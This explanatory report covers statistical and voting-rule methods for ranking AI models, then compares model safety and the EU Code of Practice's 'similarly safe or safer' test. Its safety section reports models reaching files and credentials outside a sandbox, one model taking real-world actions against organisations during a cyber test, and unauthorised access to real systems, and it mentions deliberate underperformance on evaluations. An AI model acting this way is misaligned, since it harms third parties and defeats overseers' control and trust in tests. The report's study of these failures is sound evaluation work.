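*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) examined tables of win rates from Arena for four kinds of work, and included only models with public prices.

| Kind of work | Condorcet winner | No cycles | Moderate transitivity | Strong transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing text | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Search | yes | yes | no | no |
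| Questions about images | yes | no | no | no |
| Making images | yes | no | no | no |

On questions about images, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every other model. Below it, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Gharat and colleagues' image generation table compares eight models, labelled A to H. Model A is a clear Condorcet winner, beating every other model with win rates from 60% to 74%. But B beats D (52%), D beats C (52%) and C beats B (51%), which forms a cycle. These margins are so small that chance could easily explain it. Models B, C, D and E have win rates between 48% and 52% against one another, and four equally good models would produce at least one cycle 62.5% of the time.

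Failures of strong transitivity are also weak evidence on their own. Model A wins 63% of its votes against D but only 60% against C, even though D beats C. This violates strong transitivity, but an error of a few points in any of the three rates could cause it. Eight models form 56 groups of three, and a failure in any one group means the whole table violates strong transitivity.

A better test is whether allowing for cycles improves predictions of new votes. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on Arena votes. One of their statistical models represented cycles by giving each language model four extra numbers. Models of this kind reduced the prediction error on new votes by at most about 0.02%, and they did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on pairs absent from the data used to fit them. A correction based on which language models were related used only six extra numbers and reduced the error by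 about five times as much, though mostly on ties.

This means that cycles are a minor concern when comparing chat models, and that chance is the first explanation to consider for a cycle between closely matched models. Arena's voters may still have some circular preferences, since small cycles could be too weak to detect from the votes.

### Noise, mixed groups and real cycles

To rule out chance, a researcher has to show that all three true win rates in the cycle are above 50%. This is another intersection-union test, so each of the three tests must succeed. For an 80% chance of confirming the cycle of dice, each pair needs about 780 rolls. If each model in a cycle beat the next only 51% of the time, the same chance of confirming it would require about 24,000 votes on each pair. If the researcher found the cycle by searching many groups of three, they should test it on new votes or correct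 for the search.

A cycle that passes this test can still come from voters who each have consistent preferences. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. The first and last groups prefer A to B, the first two prefer B to C, and the last two prefer C to A, so each model beats the next with two thirds of the votes. A single voter can also produce a cycle across three kinds of request, if each kind leads to a different ranking.

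Adding up the three win rates can sometimes rule out mixed rankings as the explanation. Anyone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three claims "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So if every vote follows some consistent ranking, the three win rates add up to at most 200%, even if the rankings vary between voters or requests. The win rates add up to 167% for the dice and 155% for the cycle in Arena's votes on image generation, so mixed rankings could explain both.

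Strengths that vary at random from game to game can't produce the cycle in Go. The original adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, and KataGo would win practically every game against a novice. The three win rates therefore exceed the 200% limit if the novice beats the adversary even one time in twenty, and the novice did far better than that. The adversary does well against KataGo because of something specific to KataGo.

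Mixed groups matter most when people compare many answers to one request. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) consider groups of at least three people who each rank all the answers consistently but partly at random. As the number of answers grows, a majority cycle rapidly becomes almost certain, and the chance that one answer beats all the others falls towards zero. With three people, multiplying the number of answers by 100 makes such a winner roughly ten times less likely.

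These results are consistent with the Condorcet winners in Arena's tables. Liu and colleagues consider many answers and a fixed number of people, whereas Arena has thousands of voters and only a few models per table, some clearly better than others. The result from Liu and colleagues matters more for training, where developers often use a program that gives each answer one score for how much people like it. No such scores can reproduce a majority cycle.

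It is hard to tell real cycles in Arena's data from those produced by mixing groups, because a visitor normally compares only two answers to a request. A direct test would show the same person all three pairs of answers to one request, several times and in different orders. If the cycles disappeared within each person's votes, the remedy would be to rank systems separately for different groups or kinds of request.

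### Why one fixed opponent is not enough

A common way to save money is to compare every system with the same opponent and rank them by win rate. With the three dice, whichever die is the common opponent, this method ranks the other two in the wrong order.

| Fixed opponent | Win rates against it | Resulting order | Direct match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C 5/9, B 4/9 | C above B | B beats C |
| B | A 5/9, C 4/9 | A above C | C beats A |
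| C | B 5/9, A 4/9 | B above A | A beats B |

The method is safe if strong stochastic transitivity holds, because that condition means a system that beats another does at least as well as the other against every opponent. Having no cycles isn't enough. In the previous section's example, player 1 beat player 2, but player 2 did far better than player 1 against player 3. Anyone who used player 3 as the fixed opponent would conclude that player 2 was much stronger than player 1.

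In Go, a program's ranking can depend almost entirely on the choice of opponent. The original adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo but only 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that play better than people. A test against KataGo alone would rank the adversary above every human professional. The risk of a misleading result is greatest when developers train a system against the same opponent they use for testing, because training then rewards whatever beats that opponent, including tricks that fail against other opponents.

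The damage is smaller for language models. Xu and colleagues found that the order of some models changed with the baseline they were compared against. When they instead compared all 20 models with one another and fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the results, the rank correlation with Arena's human votes rose from 0.950 to 0.964. By another measure they report, the number of pairs ordered differently from Arena's ranking fell from 17 to 13 out of 190.

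The best way to determine whether A beats B is to compare them directly. Claiming that A is stronger in general requires testing it against a range of opponents, though not necessarily all of them. If people will have a reason to exploit A's weaknesses, it also requires having someone try to find those weaknesses. Xu and colleagues propose a tournament that compares a new model mainly with models near its own level, which for a leaderboard of 20 takes five opponents instead of 19.

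## Combining many rankings by voting rules

An election turns many people's rankings of the candidates into one result. A benchmark can combine its tasks the same way, treating each task as a voter that ranks the systems from best to worst. Metrics such as accuracy and speed can be voters too. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, call a benchmark ordinal if it uses only these rankings and cardinal if it combines the scores themselves, for example by averaging them. An ordinal benchmark needs no common scale, so it can combine percentages with seconds, but it counts a lead of one point as much as a lead of fifty.

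### Three metrics that disagree

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, applied this idea to HELM, a public collection of language model tests. One part of HELM asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and records several metrics for each model. These are the results of three models on formal logic:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
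| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Suppose one model beats another if it does better on at least two of the three metrics, where shorter times and shorter answers are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each metric gives a consistent ranking, but the majority rule produces a cycle. The rule also counts length as much as accuracy, though few people would care about the differences in length when the answers are only a byte or two long.

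Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. For each subject, they searched about 30,000 possibilities, pairing 20 combinations of three metrics with every group of three models. A subject counted if it had at least one cycle, so the result doesn't mean that most comparisons are cyclic.

The Borda count is a common way to avoid cycles. It gives a system one point each time it beats another system on a metric. If there are no ties, this produces the same order as the average rank or the mean win rate, which HELM has used. On formal logic, all three models get three points. Ranking by points always produces a consistent order, but adding a new system can change the order of the existing ones.

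This happened in high school world history, where Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models by accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it moved Claude down one place in the time ranking and left GPT-3.5 where it was. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding a model reversed the order of at least one of the 105 pairs among the top 15.

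### Arrow's theorem

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid all such problems. If there are at least three systems and a finite number of voters (two or more), no rule meets all of these conditions:

- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- The result is a consistent order of all the systems, with ties allowed.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the result.
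- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how each voter ranks A against B, and not on where other systems stand.
- No voter is a dictator, meaning one whose preference between two systems always decides their order.

The Borda count and the mean win rate violate the fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Majority voting meets it but violates the second condition, because it can produce cycles. A leaderboard that ranks systems by a single headline metric makes that metric a dictator.

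If systems are ranked by their average scores instead, adding a new system can't change the order of two others, because each average depends only on that system's own scores. But averages also depend on the sizes of the gaps between scores, which rankings leave out, so averaging violates independence in Arrow's sense.

The formal logic example contains the main idea of the proof. If any two of the three metrics can outvote the third, accuracy and length put GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, and accuracy and time put Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5. A consistent order must therefore put GPT-4 above GPT-3.5, although only accuracy ranks them that way. By independence, accuracy must then win every disagreement with the other two metrics about this pair, wherever the metrics rank Qwen1.5. The full proof extends the argument to all pairs and all ways of dividing power among the voters, and in every case one voter is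 a dictator.

Independence is the most debatable condition, because other systems are not always irrelevant. Suppose A ranks just above B on three tasks, while B ranks above A on two tasks with 20 systems between them. The 20 systems suggest that B's leads are larger. The Borda count uses this information and ranks B above A, while a majority vote ranks A above B. But using it lets anyone who can add systems to the leaderboard change how large a lead seems.

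### When majority voting gives a consistent order

Arrow's first condition requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, including ones that never occur. Gordienko and colleagues drop this condition and ask which patterns of rankings make majority voting safe.

The best-known pattern is *single-peaked* rankings, where the systems can be arranged in a line so that every metric ranks one system highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. For example, the line might run from small models to large ones, with speed peaking at the small end and accuracy peaking near the large end.

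With three models, the rankings are single-peaked only if some model is never last, because the model in the middle of the line can't be last on any metric. On formal logic, GPT-3.5 is last on accuracy, GPT-4 on time and Qwen1.5 on length, so the rankings aren't single-peaked. On questions about human ageing, a different model is again best on each metric. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 is the most accurate, GPT-3.5 is the fastest and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gives the shortest answers. But the June version is second on the other two metrics, so it can go in the middle, and it beats each of the other models on two of the three metrics.

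The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 why this always works with an odd number of voters. If each metric's top-ranked system is marked on the line, the system at the middle mark beats every other system. It beats any system to its left because every metric whose mark is at the middle or to the right ranks it higher, and those metrics are a majority. The same argument applies to systems on its right. Removing the middle system and repeating the argument gives the rest of the order.

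Two other patterns guarantee a consistent order. In the first, any set of systems can be split into two groups so that every metric ranks all of one group above all of the other, though which group ranks higher may vary by metric. This guarantee requires an odd number of metrics. In the second, any two metrics order at most one pair of systems differently.

Gordienko and colleagues checked 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics on all 57 subjects. The rankings were single-peaked in 69% of cases, compared with 35% for random rankings of the same size. Majority voting gave a consistent order in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

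These figures depend heavily on which metrics are included. Four of the six metrics measure accuracy and differ only in how strictly they treat formatting. With two of these and one measure of efficiency, majority voting was consistent 99.9% of the time, mainly because accuracy had two of the three votes and almost determined the result alone. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the figure fell to 81%, and the rankings were single-peaked only 40% of the time.

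The tests also covered PMLB and OpenML, two collections of results from older machine learning programs. The next table uses accuracy, time and length for HELM; accuracy and two kinds of robustness for PMLB; and accuracy, training time and prediction time for OpenML.

| Collection | At least one pattern holds | Majority order is consistent | One system beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 65% | 81% | 84% |
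| PMLB | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | 5% | 50% | 76% |

The patterns guarantee that majority voting works, but it often works without them. Even when it produces cycles, one system sometimes beats all the others. If none does, Gordienko and colleagues suggest shortlisting the smallest group whose members each beat every system outside it. On OpenML, the shortlist helped in 18 of the 19 cases without a winner.

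### Varied tasks and stable rankings

If every task produced the same ranking, adding a weak system could never change the order of the others, but a single task would be enough. A benchmark with many tasks is useful because their rankings differ, but those differences also mean that adding a weak system can change the order of the others.

Zhang and Hardt measured this trade-off on seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. They define diversity as how much the tasks' rankings disagree, and sensitivity as the effect of changes that should be irrelevant. According to Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a software package that measures both, these include adding weak models or making irrelevant changes to a metric. For example, when scores are averaged, stretching one task's scale gives that task more influence without changing its ranking. The more diverse benchmarks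 were also more sensitive.

Later work partly qualifies this result. Gordienko and colleagues found that their patterns are more common when metrics agree, which fits the trade-off. But how metrics disagree matters as well as how much. Among cases where accuracy, time and length each ranked a different model first, about a third still met one of the conditions that make majority voting both consistent and independent of other models.

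Voting rules also differ in how often adding a new system changes the order of those already ranked. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) started with two random systems from GLUE, an older language benchmark, and added the other 28 one at a time. With the Borda count, the existing order changed about eight times on average. It changed about three times with the Copeland rule, which ranks each system by how many others it beats by majority minus how many beat it, and never with the plain average. The choice of rule also moved the human baseline by up to 13 places.

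The Borda count does better against a different threat, developers who train on the test questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to take first place, assuming that such training makes the model the best on those tasks. On a leaderboard with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median model would need 22 tasks under the mean win rate, 13 under the plain average and 12 under majority voting. Under majority voting, a model beats every rival if it comes first on more than half of the tasks. Under an average, very high scores on some tasks can make up for poor scores on others. The mean win rate limits this because a model that beats all its rivals on a task gets the same credit whether its lead is small or large.

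### Borda counts and near-copies

The example below uses invented scores to compare the main alternatives. D is a slightly weaker copy of C and joins the leaderboard later.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 30 | 67 |
| B | 75 | 65 | 65 | 75 | 50 | 66 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 90 | 95 | 40 | 71 |
| D | 69 | 59 | 89 | 94 | 39 | 70 |

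C has the highest average. Without D, majority voting gives a cycle, in which A beats B on four tasks, B beats C on three, and C beats A on three.

The Borda count gives A six points, C five and B four, so A wins. C's developer then releases D, a worse copy of C. C gains a point on every task because it always beats D, while A gains points only on tasks 1 and 2. The new totals are ten for C, eight for A, seven for B and five for D, so releasing D has moved C into first place.

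Elo ratings have the same weakness. If every pair of systems meets equally often, Elo ranks systems by total wins, as the Borda count does. Near-copies can also distort the predicted win rates. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. The best Elo fit predicts that A beats C 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to about 63%, because most of the data then comes from B's nearly even matchups with A and C.

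### Maximal lotteries

Lanctot and colleagues propose evaluating AI systems with voting rules, and they recommend one called a maximal lottery. It gives each system a probability instead of choosing a single winner. Against any fixed opponent, a system drawn with these probabilities wins, on average, at least as many tasks as it loses.

In the example, the lottery picks C with probability 60% and A and B with 20% each. B loses to A by three tasks (four to one) and C beats A by one, so the lottery's average margin against A is 0.2 × (−3) + 0.6 × 1 = 0. Its average margins against B and C are also zero, so no system beats the lottery on average, although every system loses to some rival. Adding D changes nothing, because the lottery never picks it.

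If one system beats all the others, the lottery always picks that system. The lottery also has population consistency, which means that a lottery that is best for each of two separate sets of tasks is also best for the two sets combined. No rule that always names a definite winner can have both properties. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove every system with a positive probability and hold another lottery among the rest. This puts A, B and C on the top level and D below them.

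On records of about 31,000 games of Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, the Copeland rule predicted the order of finish in new games better than Elo did, but the Borda count did worse than Elo.

A small change in who votes can also change a maximal lottery abruptly. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of voters who compare three models. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3, all with 80% of the votes. Spanish speakers agree except that model 3 beats model 1, also with 80%. If English speakers are 51% of the voters, model 1 beats both rivals and gets all of the probability. If they are 49%, the overall results form a cycle, and models 1 and 3 get about 49.5% each.

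The proposed remedy is to choose the lottery whose worst result across the groups is highest. In this example, that lottery picks model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third. It wins at least 40% of votes in either group against any opponent, while model 1 alone would win only 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers. On Arena votes, the ordinary lottery picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this robust lottery spread its probability over four models because some language groups preferred models other than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

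Most people consult a leaderboard to choose a model, not to draw one at random, so they can treat the systems with positive probability as a shortlist. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) starts from a similar concern, that someone who tries only the top few models should find one they like even if their tastes differ from the majority's. In the invented example, the average puts C and D in the top two places, so a person who tried both would in effect have tried one system.

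### Nash averaging

David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging in 2018 to deal with copies of tasks as well as copies of systems. It is based on a game in which one player picks a system to get a high score, while an opponent picks a task to keep the score low. Either player may choose at random. Each system's rating is its average score, weighted by the opponent's best mix of tasks. If several mixes are equally good, the method uses the most even one.

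In the example, every system has its lowest score on task 5, so the opponent always picks it. The ranking is therefore B, C, D, A, and the other four tasks do not affect it. B comes first although it has the lowest average of the four systems.

Lanctot and colleagues found the same behaviour in real data. On results for eight agents and 54 Atari games, the opponent would have put all the weight on a skiing game if given the raw scores, because that game's scores are large negative numbers. After they rescaled every game to run from 0 to 1, only four games had any weight, and four agents tied for first place. Rainbow, one of those four agents, won under all nine voting rules they tried. GPT-4 came first on seven of AgentBench's eight tasks, but Nash averaging gave 86.5% of the weight to the other task, and GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

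The advantage of Nash averaging is that a benchmark's designer can't favour a system by adding copies of the tasks it does well on. Under most voting rules, three copies of a task count as three votes. Lanctot and colleagues see this as useful because a designer can repeat a task to give it more weight. They are right if the repetition is deliberate, but many benchmarks contain similar tasks only because they were easy to collect.

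### Leaving some pairs unranked

Another way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to drop the requirement that the result rank every pair. The dominance relation does this. It is also consistent, has no dictator, and ranks two systems without regard to any others. In the example, it ranks C above D and leaves every other pair incomparable.

In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) compare optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network during training, on several test problems and by several criteria. They rank the optimisers by dominance on each problem, which gives one partial order per problem. They then ask which of these orders are typical and which are unusual. This keeps more of the information than merging the orders would.

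A median lies between many pairs of data points, and depth extends this idea to orders. An order lies "between" the orders in a group if it includes every comparison they all share and each of its comparisons appears in at least one of them. An order's depth is the share of suitable groups whose orders it lies between, so a typical order has a high depth.

They tested three optimisers on eight problems, measuring how well each trained a network in a fixed time and how quickly it reached a given standard. The most typical order of the optimisers had a depth of 0.65. The least typical, at 0.29, came from training an older kind of network on the text of *War and Peace*, where the simplest optimiser beat two that build on it. A single overall ranking would have hidden this exception, which matters to anyone who still trains such networks. However, the test was very small, and someone choosing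 an optimiser must still decide which problems resemble their own.

### Elections with infinitely many voters

Arrow's theorem assumes a finite number of voters. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) avoids the theorem by letting infinitely many environments vote on which of two idealised agents is more intelligent. Agents act step by step and collect rewards, as in the Legg–Hutter measure, but here both agents and environments are deterministic. Each environment votes for the agent that earns the higher total reward, or for a tie.

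A dictator would be especially bad in this election, because no single environment can measure intelligence. To prove this, Alexander takes any environment and any agent A, and records the actions A takes there. He then builds an agent B that performs the recorded actions in order and ignores everything it observes. B earns the same reward as A in that environment. So if one environment decided the ranking, every agent, however intelligent, would tie with one that only replays a list of actions. An exam with a fixed set of questions has the same problem, since a student who has memorised the answers can get full marks.

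A voting rule for this election has to say which groups of environments are large enough to win. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, call such groups majorities and give them four rules:

1. A group with no members is not a majority.
2. Adding members to a majority gives another majority.
3. If a group is not a majority, everyone outside it forms one.
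4. The environments that belong to both of two majorities also form a majority.

The fourth rule is meant to prevent cycles. If one majority ranks A above B and another ranks B above C, only the environments in both majorities are certain to rank A above C, so those environments must be able to win on their own. Ordinary elections don't satisfy this rule, because two majorities may share only one voter.

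A collection of groups that obeys all four rules is an *ultrafilter*. With finitely many voters, it always has a dictator. With three voters, for example, voter 1 is the dictator if voter 1 alone is a majority. If not, voters 2 and 3 form a majority by the third rule. Similarly, voter 2 is the dictator if voter 2 alone is a majority, and if not, voters 1 and 3 form one. If neither voter 1 nor voter 2 is the dictator, voter 3 is, because voter 3 is the only member of both two-voter majorities. The same elimination works for any finite number of voters.

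With infinitely many environments, the elimination may never end. Suppose the environments are numbered 0, 1, 2, ..., and a group is a majority if it leaves out only finitely many of them. Then no single environment is a majority. Two majorities together leave out only finitely many environments, so the fourth rule holds, as do the first two. But the third rule fails, because the even-numbered environments and the odd-numbered ones each leave out infinitely many. Satisfying it requires declaring one of these two groups a majority, and doing the same for every other such split without contradicting an earlier choice.

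Mathematicians have proved that a complete and consistent set of choices, called an ultrafilter, exists, but also that nobody can exhibit one. Each such ultrafilter ranks every pair of agents consistently and without a dictator, and meets Arrow's other conditions. However, nobody can use it to look up the result for two agents that each win in infinitely many environments.

The result depends on which ultrafilter is used. If A wins in the even-numbered environments and B in the odd-numbered ones, some ultrafilters rank A higher and others rank B higher. Alexander accepts this and suggests that different ultrafilters may correspond to different kinds of intelligence. The size of a win also doesn't matter, so earning 10,000 more counts the same as earning 0.00001 more. Alexander replies that the scale of rewards is arbitrary, since every environment has a counterpart that differs only in multiplying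 all rewards by 10,000.

Without a dictator, no finite group of environments is ever a majority. This is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to test real systems, because an agent could lose in every environment anyone will ever try and still rank higher because of the untested ones.

The comparator can also rate two agents as equally intelligent when one dominates the other. Alexander describes a team that acts like A if its first observation is an even number and like B if it is odd. Suppose A earns more than B in every environment that starts with an even number, and B earns more than A in all the others. The team then does at least as well as either agent everywhere and better than each in many environments, so it dominates both. But one of the two groups of environments is a majority, and in that group the team behaves like one of its members. The comparator therefore rates the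 team and that member as equally intelligent, however many environments the team does better in.

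## What it takes to say that one model is safer

Saying that one model is safer than another means comparing them on a list of criteria, as with capability, but people find it harder to agree on the criteria for safety. A company looking for holes in its own software would welcome a high score on a hacking test, while most other people would find it worrying. A model may also have a dangerous skill without using it, and a filter or a disconnected network can prevent harm that the model would otherwise cause.

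### Four things that "safer" can compare

Dangerous capability is what a system could do to help cause serious harm. On two measures of it, Claude Opus 5.5 is safer than Claude Mythos 5.2 because it is weaker. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's documentation of a biology exercise in which graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5.

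Propensity is what a system tends to do, and developers test it by giving a model chances to misbehave. In one of Anthropic's tests, models worked in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a program. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%.

Safeguards are the filters and monitors around a model, such as those that distinguish Fable 5.2 from Mythos 5.2. In early use, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Its filters may be letting more dangerous requests through or stopping fewer harmless ones. Anthropic considers the filters as robust as before. A proper comparison requires both the share of dangerous requests that the filters stop and the share of harmless requests that they let through.

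Conditions of deployment include who can use a system, which tools it has and who monitors it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The same model would have had far less opportunity to do so without an internet connection.

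A model that does well on one component can still cause more harm overall. Suppose that harm occurs only if a system attempts something harmful, its safeguards miss the attempt, and the system is able to finish. A model that makes fewer harmful attempts can still cause more harm if its safeguards miss a larger share of them or if it is able to finish more often.

| System | Attempts per million jobs | Share that safeguards miss | Share that succeed | Harms per million jobs |
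|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| Q | 100 | 10% | 80% | 8 |

Q attempts harm a tenth as often as P but causes more of it, because it is more competent. If Q's safeguards missed only 5% of attempts, Q would cause four harms per million jobs and be the safer system. If people then gave Q ten times as many jobs as P, Q would again cause more harm in total. In real systems, the components are also not independent, since a more competent system may be better at getting past its safeguards.

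The components often rank real models in opposite orders. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 did at least as well as Mythos 5 across the company's cybersecurity tests. An engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 got roughly twice the results of Mythos 5.1 when searching for vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 is therefore safer than Mythos 5.2 in dangerous capability, but it is much worse at staying in its sandbox, so the two are incomparable. The same will be true of most successive models, because if low dangerous capability is a criterion, a model that gains any dangerous skill cannot dominate its predecessor in safety, however well it behaves.

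A weak model can also be unsafe because it makes mistakes. A model that is bad at chemistry is of little use to a poisoner, but it may give a nurse the wrong dose for the same reason. A regulator worried about weapons and a hospital worried about errors could reasonably choose different models as the safer one.

### Average failures and worst failures

Even a single component, such as propensity, can be summarised in different ways. The next table gives invented failure rates for two models in five kinds of situation.

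| Situation | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 2% | 0.1% |
| Programming with tools | 2% | 0.2% |
| Handling private data | 2% | 0.2% |
| Running a company's servers | 2% | 0.5% |
| Requests from an attacker who has studied the model | 3% | 8% |
| Average | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Worst | 3% | 8% |

Y is safer on average, but X is safer in the worst case. If everyday questions make up 96% of use and the other situations 1% each, Y's advantage grows, and it fails about 0.2% of the time compared with 2% for X. But an attacker can choose the situation, and one who makes 20 independent attempts in the last situation has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once against X and an 81% chance against Y. The average is therefore more useful for judging the risk of ordinary accidents, and the worst case for judging deliberate misuse or failures so serious that even one is too many.

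If one model dominates another, meaning that it fails no more often in any situation, it does at least as well on both comparisons. Its average failure rate is no higher, whatever weights the situations are given. Its worst failure rate is no higher either, because the other model fails at least as often in the situation where the first does worst.

Averages over real records depend heavily on which records are included. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000.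 After finding the fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts, most of them from other kinds of work, and found no further case as severe. Four cases in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower than the first, although the models' behaviour was the same.

Very rare failures are hard to compare by testing. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million tries, a developer needs about three million tries without a failure. If two models each complete 10,000 tries without a failure, the results don't show which is safer, and one could still fail a hundred times as often as the other.

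### The European test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

European regulation formally defines when one model is at least as safe as another. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risks to society from the most capable models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). The Code is voluntary, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Act's rules for these models have applied to new releases since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

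Appendix 2 of the chapter on safety and security first defines a *safe reference model*. A model can serve as one for a particular systemic risk under three conditions:

1. Its developer released it before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or has put it through the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models. For another company's model, it assumes this only if the developer has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters.
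3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risks are unacceptable.

A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk under three further conditions:

1. After looking for ways in which the risk could materialise, the developer foresees none that differ materially from those of the reference model.
2. On relevant, up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks, the new model never scores higher than the reference model by more than "a negligible margin of error".
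3. No known difference between the models could foreseeably produce a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The condition on benchmark scores is a dominance test. These benchmarks measure skills that could contribute to the risk, so a lower score counts as safer. In this report's terms, the new model must weakly dominate the reference model once the scores are reversed. A large drop on one benchmark cannot make up for a clear rise on another, as it could if the Code used an average.

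Without some tolerance, the test would be almost impossible to pass, even for a model compared with itself. If a developer runs five benchmarks twice on the same model and no scores tie, the second run will score higher on at least one of them 97% of the time. The Code therefore allows a negligible margin of error and lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. But it also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, which makes the test stricter. Suppose the reference model scores 40 and the measurement error is two points. The tolerance might allow the new model to score 41, while a safety margin might require it to score no more than 38. The Code gives no number for either, so how hard the test is to pass depends largely on how the AI Office interprets them.

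A developer that wants to pass also benefits from using few benchmarks, because each one is another chance to fail. The Code limits this by requiring benchmarks that are relevant and at least state of the art, but it doesn't name any. Small or careless tests could also miss a real increase. The Code's evaluation standards therefore call for developers to draw out a model's full abilities and reduce the chance that it is deliberately underperforming, since a low score is evidence of safety only if the model could not have scored higher.

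The other two conditions cover risks that benchmark scores don't measure. A new model might score no higher than its predecessor on tests of persuasion but be able to hold telephone conversations, which offers another way to manipulate people. A developer might also release a model's parameters for download, which would let users remove its safeguards without changing its scores.

Suppose Mythos 5.2 were a safe reference model and a developer wanted to compare Mythos 5 with it. Mythos 5, the older model, could easily pass a capability comparison. But its rate of reaching outside the sandbox is 39%, against 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, and this known difference in propensity is directly relevant to the risk of losing control of a model. The last condition would probably prevent the exemption for that risk. If Mythos 5 were the reference model instead, Mythos 5.2 would fail the benchmark condition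 for cyberattacks despite its better behaviour. It would then have to go through the full assessment, but this wouldn't show that it was more dangerous overall.

### What the status is worth and why it applies to one risk at a time

A developer whose model is "similarly safe or safer" avoids four duties:

- It need not have independent experts evaluate the model for that risk.
- After release, it need not give outside evaluators free access to the model for that risk, including access to a version with the fewest safeguards.
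- It need not update the model's safety report every six months, but only if the model has the status for every systemic risk that the developer identified.
- It need not publish a summary of the report. If all of its models have the status, it need not publish a summary of its general safety framework either.

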